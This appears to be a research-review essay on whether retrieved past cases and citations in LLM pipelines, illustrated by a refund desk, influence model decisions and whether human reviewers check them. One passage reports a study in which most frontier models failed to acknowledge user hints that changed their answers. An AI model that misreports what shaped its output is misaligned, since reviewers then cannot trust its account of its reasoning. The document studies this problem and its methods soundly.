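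A demonstration is a sample reply that gives the model the tone, length or layout the desk wants. The reviewer should not use it to judge whether this customer deserves money, but it may still affect the model's decision. Yao and colleagues review earlier research with mixed results. In one study, random labels on demonstrations often made little difference to accuracy in classification tasks. In another, models copied the labels of demonstrations that closely resembled the new input, even when those labels were wrong. A sample letter that grants €20 for a broken kettle could therefore act as an unintended precedent, so samples about unrelated complaints would be safer.

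### Similar or cited, but without influence

The search step scores past cases for similarity to the complaint before the model writes anything, so an on-screen note that the toaster case is "87 percent similar" would be the same if the model had ignored the case. Even when a past case matches the reply, the model might have offered €12 without it.

A citation produced by the model can be correct, meaning that the passage supports the statement, without being faithful, meaning that the model used the passage to produce the statement. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, Van Dort and Heuss (2026) studied what makes a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, cite a document. They ran each question once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one, copied internal activations from one run into the other, and measured the change in the model's tendency to start a citation. An early step matched a name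 in the question, such as "Uganda", to the same name in the document. The model's internal representation of the answer was not among the strongest influences. Amplifying the components involved restored more than 90 percent of missing citations and barely changed the answers, so citing is at least partly separate from answering in this model.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested another small model using only its inputs and outputs. The model answered questions from five passages and cited one passage per sentence. They then copied four words of an answer into a passage the model hadn't cited and asked again. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited an article about him. After the edit, it cited the plot summary of a Batman television episode, although the article was still available. Citations moved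 to the edited passage for 14.0 and 14.8 percent of cited sentences on two sets of Wikipedia questions, 9.1 percent on a third, and 2.9 percent on web text. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that the model may just be following its instruction to answer from the passages, since the edited passage does contain the words. Even so, reviewers can't rely on a citation that moves this easily to learn where the answer came from.

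Documents can also influence the model's output without being cited. In an example from *ProvenAI* (2026), a model with ten documents in its context was asked whether two film-makers had the same nationality. It answered correctly and cited exactly the right documents. Removing one of the cited documents made little difference, while removing any one of seven uncited documents changed the answer or the set of citations.

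Asking a model what it relied on doesn't reliably show what influenced its answer. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) ran a hint test on eleven frontier models, using trivia and common-misconception questions with a user's suggested answer as the hint. Each model had to end with a line naming any information its answer depended on. The researchers counted a suggestion as influential if the model gave the suggested answer with it and rarely gave that answer without it. Nine of the models acknowledged only 1 to 31 percent of influential suggestions, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 10 percent and GPT-6.1 Sol at 17 percent. GPT-5 mini acknowledged 71 percent, but it also said it had relied on 65 percent of the suggestions that had made no difference. The study tested users' suggestions, not past cases, but a desk should be just as wary of a "based on case 2" line under a reply.

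Training can improve such lines. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on the results of removal tests, and its accuracy at identifying which suggestions were influential rose from chance to 86 percent.

### Auditing precedents one part at a time

A precedent's facts or its recorded decision could influence the model. The audit by Yao and colleagues separates these two effects in four steps.

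1. **Select close calls.** The researchers wrote 310 requests under paraphrased versions of nine public policies, including Airbnb's refund rules and Apple's warranty. They kept the 65 that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved between 25 and 75 percent of the time when it saw no past cases. If a request is clear-cut, the policy settles it and past cases have little room to matter.
2. **Write near-copies.** Each request got three near-copies whose facts call for approval and three whose facts call for denial. For the guest whose hot water ran out after ten minutes, one approve-side copy had no hot water at all for a whole winter stay. In one deny-side copy, the guests had left the hot tap running for an hour.
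3. **Swap the recorded decisions, then remove them.** The model saw the same three cases all marked APPROVE, all marked DENY, or with no decision.
4. **Repeat with a real retriever.** A keyword search picked three cases from a store, and the researchers then flipped the decisions recorded there.

The third step gave these approval rates for DeepSeek, which approved 51.5 percent of the requests when it saw no past cases:

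| Facts of the three cases | All marked APPROVE | No decision shown | All marked DENY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call for approval | 40.0% | 34.6% | 6.4% |
| Call for denial | 76.7% | 58.5% | 32.1% |

The label effect, *L*, is the rise in approval when the recorded decisions change from DENY to APPROVE and the facts stay the same. ("Label" here means the recorded decision.) It is an average over the two rows:

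$$L = \frac{(40.0 - 6.4) + (76.7 - 32.1)}{2} = 39.1$$

The facts contrast, *F*, uses only the column with no decision shown. It is the approval rate next to approve-side cases minus the rate next to deny-side cases:

$$F = 34.6 - 58.5 = -23.9$$

The paper gives −23.8, from unrounded figures. The minus sign means that past cases deserving approval made the model less likely to approve the new request. When the examples had no recorded decisions, DeepSeek approved the hot-water request in all six tries with the deny-side copies and in none of six with the approve-side copies. Ten minutes of hot water looked like a minor inconvenience compared with a stay that had none.

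### Results by model

In many of the original near-copies, the outcome depended on a different policy clause from the one that made the request a close call. The researchers therefore wrote a second set, the same-rule copies, which changed only the facts relevant to that clause. They also ran both sets on six Claude and GPT models. The table gives the effects in percentage points, and a dagger marks effects the study couldn't distinguish from zero.

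| Model | Label effect, original copies | Label effect, same-rule copies | Facts contrast, original copies | Facts contrast, same-rule copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +39.1 | +51.9 | −23.8 | −12.1† |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +28.2 | +31.3 | −22.1 | −13.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +11.0 | +23.1 | −27.2 | −31.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −4.4† | −3.6† | −19.0 | −40.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +23.3 | +36.4 | −19.5 | −30.3 |
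| GPT-6.1 Terra | +3.8† | +2.3† | −12.8 | −25.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −3.1† | −7.9 | −27.2 | −41.0 |

The largest Claude and GPT models, Opus and Sol, did not detectably shift towards the recorded decisions, and Sol moved slightly away from them with the same-rule copies. But the facts contrast was negative in all six Claude and GPT models, by 13 to 41 points. Opposite effects on individual requests can also average out to near zero. With the same-rule copies, marking the cases APPROVE raised Opus's approval rate for 11 requests and lowered it for 20.

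Yao and colleagues offer two explanations for the facts contrast. The model may use the approve-side cases to identify what the new request lacks, or strong cases may raise its standard for approval. Their data don't distinguish between the two. The first could be sensible reasoning, but there is some evidence that the past cases made Sol's decisions worse. Sol matched the human annotators' consensus in 94.9 percent of decisions when it saw no past cases, and less often with every set of cases shown without their decisions.

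For DeepSeek, the label effect depended heavily on how similar the examples were to the request. It was 39.6 points with near-copies of the request itself, but only 6.3 points, too small to detect, with near-copies of a different request under the same policy. The facts contrast was still −16.7 points. A wrong recorded decision may therefore do the most damage when the past case looks almost identical to the new one, and a reviewer has little reason to doubt that such a case is relevant.

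Adding a line to the prompt about past decisions reduced the label effect in DeepSeek but didn't remove it. The effect was 39.0 points in a separate run without any added instruction. It fell to 21.8 with a warning that past decisions might be wrong and that the written criteria decide, and to 29.1 with an instruction not to rely on recorded decisions. The ranges of uncertainty overlap, so the warning may not work better than the instruction. A desk that adds such a line to its prompt may still have the problem.

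The run with a real retriever showed that errors in stored decisions can carry over into a model's new decisions. Flipping every stored decision moved DeepSeek's approval rate 24.9 points towards the flipped decisions, or 15.6 points when the store held no near-copies of the request. Opus and Sol showed no detectable shift. But retrieved cases with correct decisions lowered these two models' agreement with the human consensus by 19.7 and 15.4 points, compared with showing no cases. A desk using one of these models may first want to decide whether to retrieve past cases for close calls at all.

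The exact figures probably won't hold in practice. The near-copies differed from the request in only a few details, so they matched it more closely than most cases in an ordinary file would. The researchers also chose requests on which DeepSeek wavered, and the models could only approve or deny.

Still, the audit suggests that a reviewer at the refund desk could misread how the past cases affected an offer. Suppose the three cases on the screen were kettles that never worked, all three ended in a full refund, and the draft offers €12 to a customer whose kettle has a cracked lid. The reviewer may think the earlier refunds raised the offer. With DeepSeek, they probably did. With Opus or Sol, the refunds probably had little effect, and the three dead kettles may have lowered the offer by making a cracked lid look trivial. If the reviewer finds that one of those refunds was a mistake and corrects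 the file, DeepSeek's later drafts are likely to change, while those of Opus or Sol may hardly change.

### Three ways to produce a citation

What a citation can reveal about influence depends partly on when the pipeline produces it.

Many pipelines have the model cite as it writes, as in Khan and Bhuyan's test. The passages are in the model's context and can influence the text, but which passage the model cites can depend on things unrelated to whether it supports the claim. In *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026) found that 81.8 percent of citations on a set of biomedical questions went to the first two of five documents. *CITECHOICE* (2026) reports that changing only line breaks and list markers raised its measure of citation by 6.7 percentage points.

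Other pipelines write the text first and then look for supporting passages. Those passages can't have influenced the text, though they may still support it. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach with citing during writing on four datasets, mostly with an 8-billion-parameter model. Human raters found every claim properly backed in 78 percent of answers with citations added afterwards and 69 percent of answers with citations written along with the text. On a fact-checking dataset, citing during writing was more accurate (94 against 75 percent) but supplied far fewer of the expected citations (27 against 74 percent). Adding citations afterwards may be better for a reviewer who only wants to check the statements, even though it doesn't show what the model used.

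A pipeline can also choose the evidence first and write from it. In *Attribute First, then Generate*, Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) had a model select short spans from the sources, group them into a plan with one group per sentence, and write each sentence from its group. In question answering, an automatic check found 78.7 percent of sentences supported, or 89.3 percent in a version that combined planning and writing, compared with 49.8 percent when the same model, an early Gemini, cited as it wrote. In summarisation, citing while writing did better, with 88.7 percent supported against 79.5 and 72.8 percent for the two evidence-first versions. The clearer gain was that the cited text was shorter. In question answering, it averaged 48 to 65 tokens (words or pieces of words) per sentence instead of 2,153, and people needed less than half the effort to check it. *AI Assistance for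 Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) describes a court assistant that also selects evidence first and, before writing, discards any quote it can't find in the case file.

Of the three orders, evidence first gives the reviewer the best reason to think that the passage shaped the sentence, but it isn't proof. In the prompted version of Slobodkin and colleagues' method, the writing step sees the selected spans highlighted inside the surrounding documents, so text outside the spans can also shape the sentence, as can what the model learned in training. Evidence first is also different from retrieving first. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, a 2025 survey, found that 58 percent of the approaches that draw on outside sources retrieve documents before the model writes, but a model can have a document in its context and not write from it.

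### How often cited passages support the text

A reviewer needs to know how often a cited passage supports the sentence that cites it. The most extensive recent figures come from research agents, which search the web over many steps and write a cited report. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models. For the frontier models, at least 94 percent of links worked and at least 80 percent led to a relevant page. But among the same models, the share of cases in which the page supported the specific claim ranged from 39 percent for GPT-5 Mini to 77 percent for Claude Opus 4.5. A reviewer who only confirms that a link opens a page on the right subject therefore hasn't checked whether the page supports the claim.

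Raising the limit on search and reading steps from 2 to 150 lowered the share of supported claims from 79 to 17 percent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 percent for Claude Opus 4.6.

These scores come from a strict test in which the AI judge failed any claim it was uncertain about, and a citation at the end of a passage had to support all the uncited sentences before it. Other tests give different figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one benchmark with accuracy between 78 and 94 percent and another on which the best system reached only 65 percent for citation quality. Newer models have also replaced most of those that Onweller and colleagues tested. A desk can't take its own rate from any of these studies, but it could check 100 of its own citations by hand in an afternoon or two.

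Such a check should look at the exact passage as well as the document. In one of the tests by Yeginbergen and colleagues, a small model scored 58 out of 100 for citing the right biomedical documents, but only 6 for quoting the right evidence from them. The style of the reply also affects how easily people can check it. *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin, 2024) compared systems ranging from plain quotation to free writing. People found the freer answers more useful, but the share of properly cited sentences fell by as much as half, and checking took up to three times as long.

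Errors often arise when one step of a pipeline passes a summary to the next. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traced citation errors through three open-source research systems. In one of them, Nvidia's AI-Q, the step that extracted snippets from single documents made mistakes in 3.8 percent of cases, while the step that combined several sources into notes made mistakes in 70.8 percent. When the final writing step received the original snippets instead of the notes, the share of claims with proper support rose from 64.5 to 69.7 percent, and citation precision rose from 87.6 to 94.1 percent. Each support figure has a standard error of about four points, so the gain in support may be partly chance. For the refund desk, it would be sensible to give the drafting step the past cases as the clerks wrote them and to show the reviewer the same text.

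### A removal test

To find out whether its past cases influence the replies, a product team can take them away:

1. Save everything the model received for 100 recent complaints, including the three past cases for each.
2. Draft four new replies to each complaint with nothing changed.
3. Remove one past case and draft four replies. Do the same for each of the other two, putting the removed case back each time.
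4. Remove all three past cases and draft four more replies.
5. Have blind judges record the strategy in each reply, and a script record the amount.

This comes to 20 drafts per complaint, or 2,000 in all. The pipeline mustn't search again during the test, or a new case will replace the one removed. The team also has to decide whether to close the gap left by the removed case. *Measuring GEO Visibility* (2026), a paper on how publishers' pages appear in AI answers, notes that closing the gap moves later documents up, which can affect accuracy. A neutral placeholder of about the same length avoids the shift. According to the same paper, a lost citation shouldn't be counted as an effect, because removing a document can remove its citation without changing anything else in the answer.

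Zhou and colleagues score a retrieved example's influence by how often the model makes the same offer without it. Suppose the original reply offered a partial refund, as the clerk did in the toaster case. The toaster case counts as influential if at most one of the four replies generated without it offers a partial refund, and as not influential if at least three do. If two do, the result is inconclusive.

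On close calls, chance can easily look like influence under this rule. If the past cases make no difference and the model is equally likely to offer a partial refund or request evidence, there is a 31 percent chance (5/16) that at most one of four new replies will offer the refund. To guard against this, the team applies the same rule to the unchanged drafts from step 2 and counts how many cases look "influential" when nobody has removed anything.

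Khan and Bhuyan show why such a control matters. In one version of their experiment, the model cited the unedited passage 100 percent of the time, because they had picked passages that it was already citing. With the edit, it cited the passage somewhere in its answer 79 to 90 percent of the time, which would look like a large effect without the control.

Removing all three cases together matters because the remaining cases can make up for one that is missing. For example, the model might offer €12 in all four replies whichever single case is removed, but ask for a photograph in all four when all three are gone. Testing the cases only one at a time would miss their combined effect. For the same reason, the team can't add up the three separate effects to get the total. Zhou and colleagues also note that an unchanged answer doesn't prove the model didn't use the information, which may have reinforced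 an answer it would have given anyway.

Removing a past case also can't show whether its facts or its recorded decision influenced the reply. To test this, the team can use the swap from Yao and colleagues' audit and draft four more replies with the recorded decisions changed and the facts kept the same.

A quicker method needs no new drafts. *The Laws of Context Allocation* (2026) keeps the finished text fixed and measures how much less likely the model would have been to write it without a given document. This takes one quick pass per document, but the team needs access to the model's probabilities, which many hosted services don't provide. The measure also picks up a document's influence on wording, not just on decisions. The toaster case could score highly because the reply borrowed the phrase "gesture of goodwill" from it, even if the model would have offered the customer €12 without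 seeing that case.

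## Do reviewers check, or are they reassured?

A strategy label or a past case helps the refund desk's reviewer only if she uses it to test the reply. She may instead take the label and three past cases as a sign of careful work and send the reply unchecked. Most research on this problem concerns citations in chatbot answers, which are like retrieved examples in that people can open them but often don't.

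### Citations that few people open

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. GPT-4 wrote the answers, which the researchers cut to three sentences and showed with zero, one or five citations. Some participants got citations to web pages that a search engine had found for the answer. Others got random pages found for other people's questions, so an answer about the distance to the moon might cite a page about mortgages. Each citation appeared as a number, and participants saw its web address only if they moved the mouse over it.

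Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five could easily be due to chance. After adjustment for demographics, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points, about a sixth of a standard deviation. Random citations raised it by only 0.13 (0.394 − 0.268).

The paper's abstract states that citations raised trust even when they were random, but the evidence for this is weak. The researchers report no test comparing all the answers that had random citations with the answers that had none. They compared only the random-citation answers that people had checked, and found no detectable difference from answers without citations (7.55 against 7.73). Trust was also 0.27 points lower with random citations than with relevant ones, which is puzzling because participants hovered over the citations in only about a tenth of the answers, so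 most of the time they can't have known whether a citation was relevant. Much of that gap may come from chance differences between the groups. If so, chance could just as easily have produced a rise of 0.13.

The experiment gives better evidence that people rarely check citations. Participants checked them in 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any, and 83 of 197 people checked at least once, though they may have seen only a web address. Trust was lower where people had checked, but checking may not have lowered it. Ding and colleagues draw on the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone means not monitoring them, which suggests that people checked the answers they already doubted. When people found a random citation, their trust in later answers didn't detectably fall.

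Ding and colleagues didn't measure whether the answers were right. Some of the extra trust may have been deserved, so the experiment can't show that participants were merely reassured.

*Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) also reports little checking. In its user study, people hovered over or clicked on references less than 25 percent of the time on every chatbot platform. ChatGPT had the highest rates, about 22 percent for hovering and 12 percent for clicking. Satisfaction stayed high even on platforms with less accurate references.

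Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, watched 20 people use the Copilot assistant in Microsoft's Edge browser. Citations made the answers seem more trustworthy to participants without making them feel a need to check. When they did check facts, they often went to the same sources Copilot had used. Similarly, a refund reviewer who checks a reply by rereading the three cases the model was given will miss anything those cases leave out.

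Checking an AI's sources seems to help. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) describes an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which sources made people more confident in the AI's answers. People who verified the sources were better at judging when to rely on the AI, though they still accepted some wrong answers.

### When a source seems to agree

The study by Chanda and colleagues measured whether 46 physicians' decisions were correct, and it required them all to assess the sources. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin disease. For each one, they first chose an answer alone. CORA, the assistant, then showed its own answer and the passages it cited, with relevant sentences highlighted. The physician had to mark whether each passage supported CORA's answer before keeping or changing the original answer.

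Over 736 decisions, physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones, a net gain in accuracy of about 12 points. Their reliance on CORA depended heavily on whether they thought at least one passage supported its answer:

| | At least one supportive passage | No supportive passage |
|---|---|---|
| Physician first wrong, CORA right: switched to CORA's answer (RAIR) | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
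| Physician first right, CORA wrong: kept the right answer (RSR) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Chanda and colleagues see a safety risk in the bottom row. When a passage seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases. A passage can cover the right disease and drug without containing the fact needed to answer the question, and the physicians didn't reliably notice when that fact was missing. At the refund desk, a policy clause under which customers "may receive compensation for damage in transit" would seem to support a €12 offer, but the reviewer couldn't learn from it whether €12 is the right amount or whether the customer needs to send a photograph first.

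Even so, following CORA when a passage seemed supportive usually led to the right answer. The left column covers 144 disagreements in which either the physician or CORA was right, and CORA was right in 121 of them (84 percent). Physicians ended up with the right answer in 101 of these cases, but would have had it in 121 if they had always switched to CORA's answer. CORA was also right in 50 of the 75 disagreements where no passage seemed supportive, and physicians ended up right in 40.

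Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that relying on an AI is appropriate when it is more likely than the person to be right, even if it turns out to be wrong in a particular case. They compare this to seeing the best doctor in the world and having an unlucky outcome. They would therefore object to judging these physicians by RSR alone, because by their standard many of the 15 who gave up a right answer made a reasonable choice.

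A hospital or refund desk still needs its reviewers to catch the AI's errors, and passages that seemed to support the AI's answer may have made that harder. When a passage seemed supportive, physicians adopted CORA's answer 77 percent of the time when it was right and gave up their own answer 65 percent of the time when CORA was wrong. When no passage seemed supportive, the figures were 34 and 8 percent. Physicians were therefore better at telling right advice from wrong when they saw no support for it, although the numbers are small.

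The study can't show that the citations caused these differences. Chanda and colleagues didn't randomise which answers had apparent support, and physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer. A physician who found the answer convincing may have been more likely to see support for it. The RSR comparison is based on only 48 decisions, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the 34.8 percent figure is 17 to 53 percent. No group saw CORA's answers without citations, and none reconsidered the questions without help, so the answers alone or the extra time could explain some of the overall improvement.

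### What a reviewer can verify

Fok and Weld mainly argue that an explanation improves a decision only as far as it lets the person verify the AI's answer. Suppose an AI says that a maze has a way out. Without an explanation, the person has to trust it or solve the maze herself. If the AI draws the route, she can check whether it crosses a wall. She can then accept the good answers quickly and spend her effort on the mazes the AI got wrong, so the two together can do better than either alone, which researchers call complementary performance.

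Fok and Weld support the argument with a table of 29 experimental comparisons. In five, they judge that the explanation let people verify the answer, and all five achieved complementary performance, meaning that people and the AI together outperformed either alone. Of the other 24, where the explanation didn't allow verification, 21 did not achieve it. The remaining three did, but people and the AI also achieved it when people saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence.

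The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allow verification, apparently after the results were known. They may therefore have called an explanation verifiable because it worked. A stronger test would have people rate explanations for verifiability before anyone runs the experiment.

The argument also means that an explanation can help a reviewer with a single decision even if it isn't faithful to what influenced the model. That influence matters if the reviewer wants to predict how the model will treat the next complaint.

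The items on the refund desk's screen differ greatly in what a reviewer can verify:

| On the screen | What she can compare it with | What she still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| "Delivered on 3 March" | The courier's record | Almost nothing |
| "Claims must arrive within 30 days" | The policy and the date of the complaint | Whether an exception is fair |
| The toaster case, in which a clerk offered €10 | The original file | Whether a dented toaster is enough like a cracked kettle lid, and whether the clerk was right |
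| "Offer a partial refund" | The draft reply | Whether this customer should get one |

She can check the delivery date in seconds, and anyone else who checks it will get the same answer. She can check almost as quickly that the reply offers a partial refund, but this only establishes adherence, not whether a partial refund is the right strategy. Fok and Weld borrow a distinction from research on group decisions between intellective tasks, which have a demonstrably correct answer, and judgmental tasks, which don't. Choosing a strategy for a borderline complaint is closer to a judgmental task, since the written policy often doesn't determine which strategy is right.

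A clear rule can let a reviewer verify a strategy. If the policy forbids payment without a photograph and the kettle customer attached none, she can tell that "offer a partial refund" is wrong. A label can also reveal an obvious mistake, although it can never rule one out. Anyone who sees "decline and explain" beside a complaint that the kettle caught fire should recognize the mistake, even if she can't say which other strategy is best. Labels are therefore more useful for catching gross errors than for settling close calls.

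Another of Fok and Weld's maze examples suggests a weakness in the usual way of showing precedents. They imagine an AI that has to name the nearest of three exits. Drawing only the path to its chosen exit doesn't help much, because the person needs to see all three paths to tell which is shortest. In the same way, three cases in which clerks offered partial refunds show that the offer has precedents, but not that it was better than asking for evidence. To judge that, the reviewer would also need to see cases in which clerks asked for a photograph, and what happened next.

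### When checking is worth the effort

Even if a reviewer can verify something, she may not bother. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain from it. The researchers tested this in five studies with 731 participants, who had to decide which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and, in some conditions, highlighted the route to it. The AI was usually right four times out of five. When it was wrong, the highlighted route crossed a wall.

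The highlighted route reduced overreliance in large mazes (50 by 50 squares) but not detectably in small or medium ones. People could solve a small maze about as easily as check the route, so the explanation saved them little effort. Giving the same route in words ("left, up, right") didn't help compared with showing the answer alone, probably because people had to trace it through the maze themselves. In an exploratory test, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. Participants also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct answer earned them 50 cents rather than one cent.

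The idea can be put as an inequality. A reviewer has reason to make a check when

$$p \times d \times L > c$$

where *p* is her estimate of the chance that the reply is wrong, *d* is the chance that the check would reveal the error, *L* is the loss from sending a wrong reply, and *c* is the cost of checking. As an invented example, suppose she thinks one reply in 20 is wrong, a wrong reply costs €12 and her time costs €24 an hour. Comparing a delivery date with the courier's record takes five seconds, or about 3 cents. If this would catch a tenth of the errors, it saves 6 cents on average and is worth doing. Reading three past cases in full takes 90 seconds, or 60 cents. Even if this would catch half the errors, it saves only 30 cents on average. A reviewer who skips the past cases may be making a sensible choice, and telling her to be more careful won't change the sums.

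A reviewer may find a check less worthwhile than the desk does. If the desk measures her by how many replies she clears in an hour, each check lowers her count, while the harm from a missed mistake falls on the shop. She will then skip checks that the shop would want her to make.

The inequality also helps explain how a citation could make checking both easier and less frequent. Putting the toaster case one click away lowers *c*, but if its presence makes the reply look well supported, the reviewer's estimate of *p* also falls and she has less reason to click. Which effect is larger probably depends on the item. She may check a date anyway, because comparing it takes so little effort. A past case takes more work, since she still has to read it and compare the facts after opening it, so a small drop in her estimate of *p* could be enough to stop her.

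Mazes are an unusually favourable test. The wrong routes always crossed a wall, so a careful check would almost certainly reveal the error, and *d* was close to 1. A bad partial refund has no equally clear sign of error.

Checking written text is a more realistic test. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked people to check details that an AI had apparently extracted from articles about threatened animals. On average, 30 percent of the details were wrong. One group had the whole article, another had the three passages that best matched the answer in a keyword search, and a third had an explanation that a language model wrote to justify the answer.

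People worked faster with the passages or the explanation than with the whole article. They were about as accurate with the passages as with the article, but with the explanations they accepted more of the AI's answers and caught fewer of its errors. The model had been prompted to justify even the wrong answers, though it sometimes gave reasons against them instead. For the refund desk, this is a reason to show the customer's own words or the policy clause rather than a paragraph defending the offer.

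The details ranged from simple facts, such as where a study took place, to interpretations, such as its main finding. Irons and colleagues found preliminary evidence that inappropriate reliance was worse for the complex details, and they suggest that people may need the whole article to check those accurately. Checking a strategy may likewise take more text than checking a date. A short excerpt can confirm the date the kettle arrived, but a reviewer may have to read the whole complaint to judge whether €12 is fair.

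### Why explanations sometimes help

Some recent experiments found that model explanations help people a great deal. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 80 students ten logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The students all saw answers from ChatGPT-5, which was right on six of the ten questions. The researchers chose the questions to get this ratio. Each group of 20 students saw something different beside the answer:

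| Shown with the AI's answer | Chose the AI's answer when it was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| The model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| An expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| The model's probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Students who saw the model's explanations were 24 points more accurate than those who saw only its answers. They were better at both following right answers and correcting wrong ones, so the explanations did more than reassure them. They were also the only group to beat the AI's own accuracy of 60 percent, though they still missed more than half of its errors. The groups were small, and the paper reports the same test statistic for accuracy and for error correction, which suggests a copying mistake in one of them. But a difference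 this large is unlikely to disappear in a bigger study of the same kind.

Cohen and colleagues found no such benefit with visual puzzles, where people had to work out the missing panel in a grid of shapes. In one experiment, 27 students answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0 to 49.8 percent after they saw the answer and was 48.8 percent after the explanation. Their confidence hardly changed after the answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale after the explanation. In another puzzle experiment, people who saw a language model's explanation corrected its errors only 16.2 percent of the time, the lowest rate of any group, although the differences between groups could be due to chance.

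The researchers suggest that words suit a verbal task better than a visual one. Another possible reason is that the prompts differed. For the LSAT, the model had to write one or two sentences about each answer option, so a student who disagreed with its answer could read about her own choice and might find a point in favour of it. For the puzzles, the model had to explain only the option it chose, so a student who disagreed couldn't do this.

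Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, compared one-sided explanations directly with arguments for and against the answer. They gave high-school graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, chosen because most participants couldn't solve them. Each person judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong. There were 25 people in each group:

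| Shown with the AI's answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| The model's full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| A summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

The abstract describes reasoning traces and one-sided explanations as persuasive but not informative, but the figures are more favorable to both. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of right answers by 13.6 points and of wrong answers by only 3.8. The reasoning trace raised acceptance of right answers by 14.6 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. Palod and colleagues also found that "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest (47.3 percent) among people who saw no explanation.

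Showing arguments for and against produced the lowest acceptance of wrong answers. According to the paper, only this format helped people both accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones, but in its figures the summary also did both, to a smaller extent. Each acceptance rate for wrong answers is based on about 100 judgments, so the 7.3-point advantage over showing no explanation is only about one standard error. The result is promising and fits the LSAT study, but it could be due to chance.

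Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, tested how the layout of the reasoning affects people's ability to find mistakes. Fifty participants saw solutions by GPT-5 in six formats. In some of them, the researchers had planted exactly one error, such as a wrong sum or a false premise. Four of the formats differed clearly in how they organised the reasoning:

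| Format | Preferred overall | False alarms on correct reasoning | Found the step with the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| A plan, then the solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| A series of smaller subproblems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| A template from earlier solutions, then its application | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

More people preferred the plan than any other format, but they were much better at finding errors in plain step-by-step reasoning. The template format is the closest to a strategy label with a retrieved example, since it takes a general approach from past solutions and applies it to the new problem. People found its errors only about half the time, perhaps because they had to understand the template, the solution and how the two matched.

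The study inserted errors into the reasoning for problems that GPT-5 had solved correctly, and each participant checked only one problem in each format. The percentages are therefore based on at most 50 judgments per format, split between correct and altered reasoning. We can't tell from them how well people would judge a three-word label, which is far shorter than a template. But they are a reason to be wary of choosing a screen by asking reviewers which one they like.

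Several differences between these experiments could explain the mixed results. The LSAT students could compare the explanation with the full argument line by line, while Palod and colleagues deliberately chose problems that participants couldn't verify. The LSAT explanations also covered every option, and students earned 10 shekels (roughly $3) for each right answer, while the exam study paid 25 cents for each correct judgment. According to the cost-benefit account, better access to the evidence, a discussion of the alternatives and higher pay should all encourage useful checking, but no experiment has separated their effects.

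A bare strategy label has few of these advantages. It shows which strategy the model chose but gives the reviewer no reason to consider the others. The refund reviewer does have the complaint in front of her, which helps. Adding one sentence on the arguments for and against each strategy would bring the screen closer to the LSAT condition, though such sentences could still misstate the facts or the model's real reasons.

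### What similar cases do to judgment

Retrieved examples might be easier to use than a written explanation, because people often reason by comparing cases. Researchers have compared such examples mostly with feature-based explanations, which mark the parts of the input that contributed most to the AI's answer. In the kettle complaint, this kind of explanation might highlight "cracked lid" and "full €40".

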